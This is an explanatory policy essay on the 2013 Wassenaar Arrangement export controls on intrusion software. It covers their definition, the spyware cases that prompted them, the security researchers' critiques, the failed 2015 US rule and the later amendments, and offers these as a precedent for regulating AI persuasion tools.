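# What the Export Controls on Intrusion Software Teach About Regulating AI Persuasion Tools

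## What is an export control, and why was one placed on intrusion software?

An export control is a law that requires a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. These laws cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses, such as infrared cameras that can help firefighters or snipers. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that keep common lists of these items, added tools for breaking into computers and phones and spying on the people who use them. Human rights groups had campaigned for the change, but the wording also covered much of the work security researchers do to find flaws and get them fixed. The United States did not settle on a corrected version until 2022.

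AI persuasion tools now raise a related problem. These are systems built or adapted to change what people believe or do through generated messages or conversation, such as a chatbot that a political party sets up to win over undecided voters one at a time. Sentiment-targeting means inferring people's emotions, opinions or susceptibility from data to choose whom to address and how. For example, a program might scan public posts, pick out the people who seem frightened about crime, and send a message about crime only to them. The problem is whether governments could define such systems well enough to license their export, or control them in some other way, without crippling legitimate research. The control on intrusion software is probably the closest precedent.

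### From a list entry to a licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where its founders reached agreement in 1995. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western states had restricted sales to the Eastern bloc during the Cold War. Unlike CoCom, it targets no particular country, and Russia was a founding member. The Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 current member states. China and Israel are not among them, but *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study by Bromley and Maletta (2025) for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts at least 22 non-member states, including Israel, that apply the dual-use list.

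Any member can propose a new entry for a control list, which describes items by their technical features. Experts from the member states negotiate the wording in confidence during the year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna, usually in December, decides whether to adopt it. Adoption requires consensus, so a single state can block it. Russia blocked several additions in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, responded by adopting their own controls on those items.

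The members have also agreed on criteria for the dual-use list. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), an item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members should then consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group, whether states can effectively control its export, whether it is possible to write "a clear and objective specification" of it, and whether another regime already controls it. These criteria are harder to apply to software than to a machine tool, because software can be downloaded across borders and the same code can serve opposite purposes.

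SIPRI describes the control lists as politically rather than legally binding, so a new entry binds no exporter until a state writes it into national law. *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner, 2014) puts the delay at a few months in some countries and two to three years in others. The EU's latest update incorporated decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups had made in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, September 2026).

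The exporter then classifies its product. Suppose an American company has a foreign buyer for its infrared camera. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, keeps a control list on which every entry has a code. The company compares the camera's technical features with the entries and chooses a code. If it can't tell which one fits, it can ask the department to decide. A product that is under the department's authority but matches no entry goes into a catch-all class called EAR99, and it usually needs no licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or intended use raises concern.

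A company applies for a licence if the code, the destination and the buyer together require one. Bromley and Maletta explain that, under Wassenaar's guidelines, states should ask for a description of the item and its performance, the names of the applicant, the purchaser and the end-user, and the end-use. Officials check whether the application is plausible, including whether the customer exists and the quantity makes sense. They then approve it, sometimes with conditions, or refuse it. Refusals are rare. Maurer and colleagues report that BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal year 2013 and denied 177, about 0.7 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret, since companies presumably don't apply for sales they expect BIS to block.

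### The terms that widen or narrow a control

Most controlled trade doesn't go through that procedure because it moves under a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export a listed item without applying if the exporter meets stated conditions. A government might, for instance, limit the exception to certain destinations and require the exporter to keep records of what it sent to whom. In 2013, 1.4 per cent of US exports moved under licence exceptions and only 0.3 per cent under licences. So the wording of the exceptions can matter more to an ordinary exporter than the wording of the list.

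Many states also have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items depending on what the buyer may do with them. It can cover a product that does the same job as a listed one but falls just short of the technical thresholds, or one too new to be listed. Italy used this kind of power in 2012 in response to a Bloomberg report that an Italian firm, Area SpA, was installing a monitoring centre in Syria. The government required authorisation to export such a system to Syria's state telecommunications company.

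An end-user control restricts supply to a named person or company, with little or no regard to the item's technical features. A government can therefore add or remove a name without redefining a technology. In November 2026 the Council of the EU added 15 Russian entities to its list of organisations subject to tighter export restrictions, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). It removed another organisation after it stopped the conduct that had led to its listing and gave assurances about its future trade.

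Under US law, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Texas gives a foreign national in the same office access to controlled technology or source code, that counts as a deemed export and may need a licence. The rule matters a great deal to software firms and university laboratories because they hire from around the world.

The phrase "specially designed" also narrows a control. It limits the control to items made for the controlled function, excluding those that can merely perform it. An ordinary laptop can run a wiretap, but nobody designed it to, so an entry for specially designed wiretapping equipment does not cover it. Wassenaar's separate list of military goods covers electronic surveillance equipment only where it is "specially designed for military use", and Maurer and colleagues point out how much that restricts the entry. The test is harder to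 apply to software, because the evidence of a program's purpose is mostly in brochures, contracts and its designers' minds.

The other device is an exemption for software and technology "in the public domain", which Wassenaar's general rules define as made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Open-source software normally qualifies even though it carries a copyright licence. The rules also exempt basic scientific research and software that is sold to anyone in shops and can be installed without much help. Encryption has stricter rules. The public-domain exemption applies only to published material, so a researcher who shares a finding privately with one foreign company can't rely on it.

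### What Wassenaar leaves alone

All these rules concern transfers. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, stresses that Wassenaar does not cover the development, production, possession or use of anything on its lists. A company in a member state can write spyware and sell it to the police at home, and the police can use it against a journalist, without any Wassenaar rule applying. National law may forbid some of this.

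The group also cannot make its members refuse a sale. Each state decides on its own licences, and one state's refusal does not oblige another to refuse a similar deal. For items on the stricter parts of the dual-use list, a member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal must tell the rest within 60 days. Members face little pressure beyond that. Each state also enforces its own controls. In the United States, when Maurer and colleagues wrote, a criminal violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

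### The Arab Spring cases

The trade in surveillance tools grew largely out of public view. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2011 that the retail market had gone from almost nothing in 2001 to around $5 billion a year. Then the Arab uprisings brought down governments whose archives showed who had been selling them these tools.

In August 2011 the newspaper's reporters described an abandoned room in Tripoli from which Muammar Gaddafi's agents had spied on Libyans' emails and chats. The equipment came from Amesys, a subsidiary of the French technology firm Bull. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau Recommends* (2011) summarizes one exchange found in the files, in which a man told his lover he was going into hiding because he feared his opposition to the regime had made him a target. According to AFP's *French spy-tech firm confirms 2007 deal with Kadhafi* (2011), Amesys acknowledged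 a 2007 contract and noted that Libya had by then improved its relations with the West.

That is good evidence of a sale and of spying, but the evidence of harm was thinner. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Was Gaddafi ‘cyber spying’ on opponents in the UK?* (2011) reported no evidence that anyone had come to harm as a result of the Amesys system. Gaddafi's spy chief had summoned one person, whose name appeared in a draft of the system's manual, to explain some emails, but nobody could say whether the summons was connected to the name's appearance in the manual.

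Gamma International, a company based in Britain and Germany, sold FinFisher, which broke into the target's own computer instead of monitoring network traffic as Amesys's equipment did. The product first drew attention when it emerged that Egypt's state security service had negotiated to buy it. In *From Bahrain With Love* (2012), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab analyzed malicious software that had reached Bahraini dissidents and concluded that it appeared to be FinSpy, a component of FinFisher. The activist group Bahrain Watch (2012) reported that somebody later tried to get into a Gmail account with a password stolen during the analysis, and took this as a sign that Bahrain's government was acting on what the software collected. A member of the group complained in The Intercept's *Leaked Files German Spy Company Helped Bahrain Track Arab Spring Protesters* (2014) that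 Gamma always described its product as a tool against human and drug trafficking.

Korzak names a third company, Hacking Team of Italy, among those whose dealings set off the campaign for controls. In its brochures, the company promised a product that bypassed antivirus programs and firewalls. The fullest evidence about its customers emerged in July 2015, too late to influence the 2013 negotiators, when an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal data. Journalists used the data to identify clients in the security agencies of more than 20 countries, including Sudan.

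### The proposals of 2013

Human rights groups drove the call for new controls, as the policy researcher Tim Maurer told a US congressional briefing in the Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016). One of them, Privacy International, threatened to sue the British government for failing to control surveillance exports. Existing lists covered surveillance products only by accident. Britain had controlled FinFisher under an entry on encryption, because the software contained some. Maurer and colleagues thought this a poor basis for control, since a manufacturer could escape it by removing the encryption, and governments were likely to relax the encryption rules anyway.

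Britain and France, both heavily criticized for allowing such exports, each submitted a proposal to Wassenaar. Britain's covered what became "intrusion software", under the working title "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". France's covered systems for monitoring internet traffic across whole networks. In 2014 Maurer and colleagues wrote only that the entries "apparently" came from these two governments, which was reasonable caution because members negotiate in private. Maurer dropped the qualifier in testimony two years later. The proposals roughly match the scandals in each country, with the British text aimed at products like Gamma's and the French text at products like those of Amesys.

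All 41 states that then belonged to Wassenaar, including Russia, accepted both entries in December 2013. The agreed definition of intrusion software covers software made to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then take or change data or run outside instructions. In a statement on the website of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, Privacy International cautiously welcomed the result as the first recognition that spying tools needed export controls. This was a slight overstatement, because members had already added equipment for intercepting mobile phones to the control list in 2012.

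The campaigners had got intrusion software onto a list that states had created for a different purpose, to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. Wassenaar members still judge items by their military significance. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that no longer had any. When members announced the 2013 entries, they cited a possible threat to "international and regional security and stability" and did not mention human rights.

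Maurer and colleagues argued that surveillance technology falls within Wassenaar's scope because it can add to a state's military strength and help it spy abroad. Bromley and Maletta are less comfortable with the label "dual-use" and would call these tools "single-use", because companies design them solely for police and intelligence agencies. Maurer saw the entries as a precedent that brought human rights into Wassenaar for the first time, but the precedent applied only to the choice of items to control. Wassenaar had no rule requiring its members to consider human rights when deciding on a licence, so an official could correctly classify a piece of spyware under the new entry and still approve its sale to a government that jails dissidents.

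## How did the 2013 definition work, and why did it catch security researchers?

The control on intrusion software has two parts, nearly 140 pages apart in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015). A glossary at the back defines intrusion software. The items that need a licence are listed earlier, in the category for computers, and intrusion software itself is not one of them. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a 2015 report for the digital rights group Access, Collin Anderson attributed some of the confusion about the control to this separation.

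### The definition

Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. Its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". It must also either extract or change a device's data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that instructions from outside can run.

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and other products that watch what happens on a device. Protective countermeasures are techniques that make it harder to run malicious code, and the list gives three examples. Data execution prevention marks areas of memory as holding only data, so the computer won't run code that an attacker puts there. Address space layout randomisation loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. A sandbox isolates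 a program from the rest of the system. If a malicious web page takes over a sandboxed browser, it still can't read the user's files.

A program's execution path is the order in which it carries out its instructions. An attacker might change that path by sending someone a document that exploits a flaw in a word processor. When the person opens it, the word processor stops running its own code and starts running code hidden in the document.

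Together, the two conditions exclude a lot of ordinary software. A backup program copies data off a computer, but it isn't designed to hide from antivirus software, so the definition doesn't cover it. The definition does cover a program that conceals itself, records keystrokes and sends the passwords to a stranger.

The glossary also excludes some products by name. It excludes hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine; debuggers, which let a programmer pause a program and look inside it; and reverse-engineering tools, which help people work out how a program functions without its source code. It also excludes digital rights management software, which stops people copying films and games, and software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs to track or recover a device. Security research is not on the list. Privacy International wrote in *Export controls and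 the implications for security research tools* that it was unclear why the experts had exempted debuggers and not research products.

Most entries for computers are easier to apply because they contain numbers. In the 2015 list, a digital computer needs a licence if its "adjusted peak performance", a measure of calculating speed, is above 8 weighted teraflops. The list gives the formula, so an exporter can calculate the figure from the computer's specifications. There is no such calculation for deciding whether a program "defeats" a countermeasure.

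### The items that needed a licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists three new entries that refer to intrusion software (4.A.5, 4.D.4 and 4.E.1.c). Two older entries, 4.D.1.a and 4.E.1.a, cover whatever is needed to make or use other items in the category, so they automatically apply to the new ones.

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
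| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same four functions |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |
| 4.D.1.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce items under 4.A.5 or 4.D.4 |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using those items |

The drafters had a sensible reason for leaving out intrusion software itself. They told Privacy International that a control on malware would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to share samples. A laboratory that finds a new virus wants to send it to colleagues abroad the same day. On paper, the control would also have applied to a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone.

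But "technology" has a wide meaning in export control. It includes plans, manuals, training, consulting and working knowledge, and "development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing. 4.E.1.c therefore restricted much of what the drafters had just left free. A researcher could send malware abroad without a licence, but might need one to explain how to write it.

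The older entries are also broader than they seem. Entry 4.D.1.a covers software for producing any software in its part of the list, including software covered by 4.D.1.a itself. Read literally, it covers tools for making spyware consoles, tools for making those tools, and so on without end. This standard wording probably does little harm in the case of machine tools, but programmers build tools out of other tools all the time.

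### Four items under the text

Commercial spyware suites such as Gamma's FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System are the easiest items to classify. The program installed on the target's phone hides from antivirus software and sends back data, so it is intrusion software, which itself needs no licence. But Anderson went through both companies' catalogues and manuals and showed that nearly everything the customer needs to run it does require one. 4.D.4 covers the console on which an officer lists targets and sets up infections, because it is software for generating and operating intrusion software. It also covers the server that gathers the stolen data, because that is software for communicating with intrusion software. 4.A.5 covers FinFly ISP, a device that sits inside an internet provider's network and inserts the spyware into files as people download them. According to Anderson,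 it gave the authorities in Turkmenistan access to all of the country's international internet traffic.

So the two-level design worked well on the products that the human rights groups had complained about, because a police force can't do much with the phone program if it has no console or server. But the exemption for software on general sale left cheaper spyware uncontrolled. FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per device and came with training and support. BlackShades cost $40, and Anderson notes that attackers linked to states had used it against dissidents too.

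Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. The testers' software typically builds an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), sends it to a machine on the network and opens a connection to whatever is now running there. A realistic test has to get past the antivirus software, as a criminal would, so testers often plant intrusion software. Their product generates, delivers and communicates with that software, and any one of those functions is enough to bring the product under 4.D.4.

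Metasploit, a popular testing framework, was not covered because its code is open source. Commercial products were harder to classify. Anderson expected most of them to qualify for the exemption for software on general sale, but acknowledged that some vendors might sell only to security professionals to keep their tools away from criminals. That precaution could disqualify them, because the exemption requires software to be sold "without restriction". Privacy International left open whether the control would cover the large developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first proposed US rule, would have covered them, and listed testing products that use intrusion software among the controlled items.

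Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a browser made by a company in Oslo. The researcher sends the company a short program that uses the flaw to break out of the browser's sandbox and open the computer's calculator. Opening the calculator is harmless, but it proves that a stranger could run anything else the same way. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities." He said that without a working exploit, researchers can't claim that the flaws they write about exist.

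The attachment defeats a countermeasure and runs outside instructions, so it counts as intrusion software, which can be sent to Oslo without a licence. The covering letter may need one, because it explains how to get round the sandbox and make the attack work every time, which is arguably technology for developing intrusion software under 4.E.1.c. The public-domain exemption doesn't cover a private letter, and the exemption for basic scientific research probably doesn't apply because the work has a practical aim. The researcher could post everything on a public website without a licence, but criminals could then read about the flaw before the company had repaired it.

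The drafters told Privacy International that the control would not catch vulnerability reports, because it applied only to items specially designed to develop, deliver or instruct intrusion software. That is a fair reading of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, but 4.E.1.c, the entry that matters here, has no such limit on the information it covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security read that entry as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The Bureau did add the word "required" to its version, which narrows the entry to information "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. That would exclude incidental parts of the researcher's letter, but hardly the part about the sandbox.

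According to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of the Tokyo edition of Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into popular devices and programs for prizes, because it feared that Japan's version of the control could put the company and the contestants at legal risk. The withdrawal suggests that lawyers at a large firm could not rule out prosecution, though it doesn't show that Japan would have prosecuted anybody.

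*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014), the fullest critique of the definition, relies heavily on examples of security products that modify other programs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. Detours, a Microsoft library, rewrites the code of other programs in memory, and developers use it to monitor and patch software. Bratus and colleagues concluded that Detours "squarely fits" the definition.

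The definition probably doesn't cover BlackICE or Detours. Changing an execution path is only half of what it requires, and no one has shown that either product was specially designed to hide from antivirus software or defeat a countermeasure. Anderson put BlackICE outside the definition for this or a similar reason. The Internet Governance Project made the text look broader than it is by calling the execution-path clause the core of the definition. So did critics who cited browser add-ons, which alter how a browser runs but do so through an interface that its makers provide.

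Bratus and colleagues give a better example: hot-patching, which means repairing a program while it is running. Engineers do this on servers that can't be switched off. If the system uses address space layout randomisation, which puts a program's parts at random places in memory, the patching software must first scan the memory to find them, and this arguably defeats the randomisation. It then alters the program's execution path to insert the repair, so a hot-patching tool could meet both conditions. The tool itself would still need no licence, but 4.D.4 could cover the software a company uses to generate patches and deliver them to its customers' machines, and 4.E.1.c could cover any know-how its engineers shared with a foreign partner.

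The exclusions do little to solve this, because they name finished products, while the definition describes operations that many products share. Bratus and colleagues give the example of a debugger, which contains a component that interrupts another program and diverts it to new instructions. A complete debugger sold with a graphical interface is exempt. A judge might decide that the component alone is not a debugger and therefore not exempt, although engineers often improve debuggers by working on such components and releasing them separately.

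### Were the critics right?

Bratus and colleagues object more broadly that the definition equates a technique with one of its uses. They compare techniques for altering a program's execution to a carpenter's saws and hammers. In a later note, *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) argued that describing a capability without regard to intent may suit other kinds of goods but fails for software.

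They also think the two-level design makes things worse. It depends on a clear line between a program and the tool that produces it, and in software that line keeps moving. Programmers write something by hand, then put the useful parts into a library, and eventually build a tool that generates the code. Security researchers work the same way. Large programs contain far more bugs than anyone can fix, so in one line of research, automatic exploit generation, a tool tries to produce a working exploit for each bug, and developers fix the bugs for which it succeeds. Such a tool generates intrusion software, so it falls under 4.D.4.

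An earlier version of the critique, by Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), gives an example from the history of defence. In return-oriented programming, an attacker strings together fragments of code already in the target instead of inserting new code. Early defences did not allow for attackers automating the search for these fragments. Researchers experienced in attack expected it, but the danger was less clear to vendors until someone built compilers that did the job automatically, which gave defenders something to test their systems against. Those compilers would also fall under 4.D.4. This seems to be the strongest part of the critique, because it doesn't depend on stretching the definition. The compilers do produce software that defeats countermeasures, and defenders need them.

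Anderson's defence is more practical. Anderson wrote that none of FinFisher's or Hacking Team's products had "any conceivable, legitimate use" in strengthening security, which made them easy to tell apart from auditing tools. Anderson also argued that research on vulnerabilities is separate from developing intrusion software, and that the control does not cover even the sale of exploits.

The description of the two companies' products is accurate, but most of the evidence for telling those products apart from auditing tools came from outside the definition. Anderson advised officials to look at a product's advertising, its customers, the seller's business partners and the support contract. The code alone may not be enough, since Gamma built one of its tools, FinTrack, on BackTrack, an open-source program that security auditors use.

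Anderson also conceded that the definition bears "more than a passing resemblance" to normal security work, and that it would stifle research if officials applied it to exploits on their own. As a remedy, the report urged officials to avoid broad interpretations. That is good advice, but it implies that the text allows such interpretations, and a researcher deciding whether to send an email to Oslo can't rely on an official's restraint.

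So Anderson was right about the products at the centre of the campaign and many of the other items critics worried about, such as Metasploit and BlackICE, but the critics were right about private exploit reports, commercial testing products and tools that generate exploits. Most of the damage came from the technology entry and the word "generation". Wassenaar members later amended the technology entry to exempt vulnerability disclosure.

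The control was usefully broader than Anderson thought in one respect. The technology entry, 4.E.1.a, covers technology for using the consoles and servers, so at least some user training after a sale would probably have needed a licence. Anderson read the entry as covering only development, which would leave out user training and support after a sale.

### Narrower ways to write it

Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing the term "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning, roughly, a program designed to transmit data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from the device's user or administrator. They reasoned that nobody can spy on a computer without getting data out of it. Their definition would cover neither a firewall nor the exploit that opens a calculator.

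The proposal has its own problems. Permission counts as informed only if the user sees a clear account of what the program will access and everyone who will receive the data. Bratus and colleagues thought phone apps would be safe because phones ask users to approve access to sensitive data. But a user who lets an app see their location may not learn who else gets it, so the definition might have caught many ordinary apps. It would also have controlled the spyware itself, including the samples that antivirus companies exchange.

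In the same month, the members adopted another entry that could have served as a model, 5.A.1.j, which covers systems that monitor internet traffic across whole networks. Such a system needs a licence only if it performs all five of these functions. On a "carrier class" network, such as a national backbone, it must analyse the content of traffic, extract selected parts of it and index them. It must also be specially designed to search by personal details, such as a name or email address, and to map the relationships of a person or group. The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network's service. Anderson took the marketing exclusion to cover companies such as Phorm and NebuAd, which inspected people's internet traffic to target advertisements at them.

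This entry drew little protest, probably mainly because of the cumulative test. Plenty of network equipment inspects traffic, but very little also maps who knows whom.

The drafters could perhaps have written the intrusion software entry in the same way. FinFisher and Remote Control System hid on a device, sent its data back and let one customer manage many infections from a single console. An entry that required all these features would have covered both suites but not exploit reports. It might still have covered some penetration-testing products, since testers also manage many machines at once.

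However, a cumulative test excludes any product that lacks even one of the listed functions. Anderson found no indication that 5.A.1.j would cover Blue Coat's traffic-inspection equipment, which had turned up in Syria. Area SpA was installing a monitoring centre there that combined parts from several companies. Anderson thought the part most likely to need a licence was MCR Studio, Area's software for finding relationships among people. Without that software, the entry might not have covered the installation at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to a partial remedy in American law, which also prohibits unlicensed exports of equipment that the exporter intends to be combined with other equipment into a listed type of system.

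## Why did the first US rule fail, and how was the control repaired?

The United States normally writes new Wassenaar entries straight into its own regulations. For intrusion software, BIS instead published a draft on 20 May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment. In testimony to two House subcommittees, Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, called this step unprecedented (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016). The United States had already agreed to the technology entry at Wassenaar when officials drafting the regulation began to worry that the entry covered much more than they and their industry advisers had understood.

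### The draft of May 2015

The proposed rule would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed almost no licence exceptions beyond one for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Software on general sale would have lost its usual exception, and penetration-testing products that contained encryption would have lost the encryption exception under which companies had been exporting them. BIS expected to make up for this by granting broad licences for certain buyers and destinations, but companies would still have had to apply for them.

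Licensing officers would have looked favourably on sales to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, to established business partners in a group of friendly countries, and to a few allied governments, including Britain's. They would have judged other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. But they would have applied a presumption of denial to anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence in a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Manufacturers don't know about most flaws when researchers first find them, so the clause would have most restricted tools for working with the newest flaws.

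The application was demanding. The exporter had to describe the product's functions, identify components from other manufacturers and explain how the product kept out rootkits and zero-day exploits. BIS could also ask for the source code that implemented the controlled functions.

BIS wrote in the notice that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS". It asked companies how many more applications they would have to file, how many of those would be for deemed exports, and whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It believed that the encryption controls already covered most of the products.

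### Thousands of licences and a censored dissertation

By the deadline BIS had more than 260 comments, "virtually all of them negative" according to Wolf. The total eventually came to almost 300.

Martin and Willis (2015), of Google's legal and security teams, wrote that Google would have to request thousands, maybe tens of thousands, of licences. Its engineers discuss software flaws across many countries by email, instant message and bug-tracking system. Even some face-to-face conversations could need a licence, presumably because of the deemed export rule. Google had also paid more than $4 million to outside researchers, from the United States and more than 30 other countries, for finding flaws and improving open-source software. It wanted a standing exception for anyone reporting a flaw to the manufacturer so that it could be fixed.

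Google estimated the number of licences itself and had a strong incentive to choose a high figure. But BIS had processed fewer than 25,000 applications for all kinds of goods in fiscal year 2013, so even the low end of its estimate would have meant a lot of extra work from a single firm.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital rights group, reported that the ethics board of Northumbria University in England had already censored a student's dissertation. The board thought the work, by Grant Wilcox, might fall within Wassenaar's definitions. The Foundation did not believe the controls required this. The American draft had no force in England, so it can't have been the cause. The episode shows that a cautious institution may censor research when it can't tell what a control covers.

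The Foundation also thought the draft was probably unconstitutional. Making people get permission before they share information is a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. A federal appeals court had sided with the Foundation in 1999 in a case about encryption source code. A regulation with criminal penalties must also be clear to a person of ordinary intelligence. No court tested these arguments against the draft, because BIS never brought it into force.

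*Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (Anderson, 2015), which Anderson filed with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups, is harder to dismiss as special pleading because these groups wanted a control on spyware. They objected that BIS's proposed rule would cover more than spyware.

### Whose fault was it?

BIS created some of the problems itself by removing Wassenaar's exemption for software on general sale. Anderson and the five groups argued that this was a unilateral control that would burden American firms and researchers, while many of the spyware makers were based elsewhere. BIS had defended the change as consistent with its encryption rules, but the groups replied that some tools for developing exploits contain no encryption, so the draft would bring new products under control.

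"Rootkit" and "zero-day" were also American additions, and BIS hadn't defined either. The joint filing pointed out that researchers often publish a flaw by releasing a module for a testing framework. Anyone can write such a module, so the framework's maker can't promise that the product will never support a zero-day exploit. BIS could have dropped this clause, the near-worldwide licence requirement and the demand for source code without asking any other government.

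BIS could not do the same with the wording it had copied from Wassenaar. Under the 2013 entries, products for "communication with" intrusion software needed a licence, and commenters told BIS that this covered malware-recovery tools, which interact with malicious software to regain control of an infected machine. The technology entry covered private explanations of how an exploit works. Under a more lenient US licensing policy, the researcher in Boston would have had an answer sooner but would still have needed a licence for the letter to Oslo. Martin and Willis concluded that only the annual meeting of Wassenaar members could correct the scope.

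Anderson and the groups were more hopeful about a domestic fix. They wanted BIS to restore the exemption for software on general sale, create an exception for defensive use by private buyers, and apply the technology entry only to government buyers and to military or police purposes. These changes would have solved much of the problem for people exporting from the United States, but they would not have helped researchers in other member states.

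Soon after publishing the draft rule, BIS tried to settle matters by posting answers to 32 questions. It wrote that information about a flaw and its causes would not need a licence, but information "required for" developing, testing, refining and evaluating intrusion software would. Google doubted that information about a flaw would always be exempt. The distinction is hard to apply because a good account of why a program fails often explains much of how to attack it. Bratus (2015), in a public comment, told BIS that the answers had not fixed the rule's breadth or ambiguity, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cited the number of questions as evidence that the rule was vague. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*, the answers set off another round of protest.

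Wolf told Congress that security specialists understood the terms differently from the export control agencies and the other Wassenaar states. That seems right, and it helps explain how 41 governments agreed on a text that alarmed so many of the people who had to work under it.

### Back to Wassenaar

More than a hundred members of Congress asked Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, to stop the rule (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker gave way. In a letter that the trade newsletter WTTL (2016) quoted, she told industry groups that the United States would ask Wassenaar to delete the entry on technology for developing intrusion software and would keep discussing the entries on hardware and software. She warned that all 41 Wassenaar members had to approve any change, and promised that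 BIS would not adopt a rule on these items without first proposing it for public comment.

The technology entry that the United States sought to delete is still on the list, but the members agreed on three changes to the text over the next two years.

The first change replaced "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control" in the list of functions that make hardware and software subject to export control. Command and control is security jargon for sending orders to malicious software already on a victim's machine. The console on which a police officer runs Hacking Team's spyware does this. A recovery tool that only interacts with the malware probably doesn't, so it should now be outside the entry.

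Members probably agreed on this change in December 2016, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's archived *FAQs* list only the other two changes under 2017. It evidently didn't satisfy the eight members of Congress who wrote to the new national security adviser, Michael Flynn, in early 2017 to urge further renegotiation. BSA (2017), a software trade association, applauded their letter.

The most important change came that December, when members added a note to the technology entries exempting technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Grooten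 (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, read the changes as also protecting botnet takedowns, in which investigators cut off a criminal's control over a network of infected machines.

With this note, the letter to Oslo no longer needs a licence. But the exemption depends on who receives the information and why. It doesn't apply if the researcher sends the same letter to a friend in Oslo who collects exploits, because the friend isn't responsible for fixing anything.

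The remaining change exempts software that is specially designed for, and limited to, providing basic updates and upgrades. This partly addresses the concern about hot-patching, the repair of programs while they are running. A company can now export a product that only delivers patches, but a general tool for rewriting programs in memory might still be too versatile to count as "limited to" updates.

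### What still needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took almost four more years to bring the amended entries into American law. Its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* explain most clearly what the entries cover. An exploit alone still needs no licence under them because it counts as intrusion software, which was never on the list, though a military exploit may need one under separate weapons rules. Unpublished know-how for developing exploits remains on the list, except in the exempt activities. A commercial product specially designed to deliver exploits also remains on the list. BIS gives the example of a kit for jailbreaking phones, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions.

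The control still covers penetration-testing products specially designed to launch exploits that evade a device's defences and take or change its data. BIS excludes port scanners, which look for open connections on a machine, and vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them. Testing tools that make no attempt to avoid detection are also not covered.

However, many testing products contain encryption, and BIS continues to handle those under its encryption rules. An exporter might have been able to avoid the new restrictions simply by adding encryption to a product. BIS closed this gap in 2022 by writing a matching restriction on hostile use into the encryption exception.

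The rule also doesn't cover remote use. A tester who runs the software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network isn't exporting it. If the client downloads the software, that may be an export.

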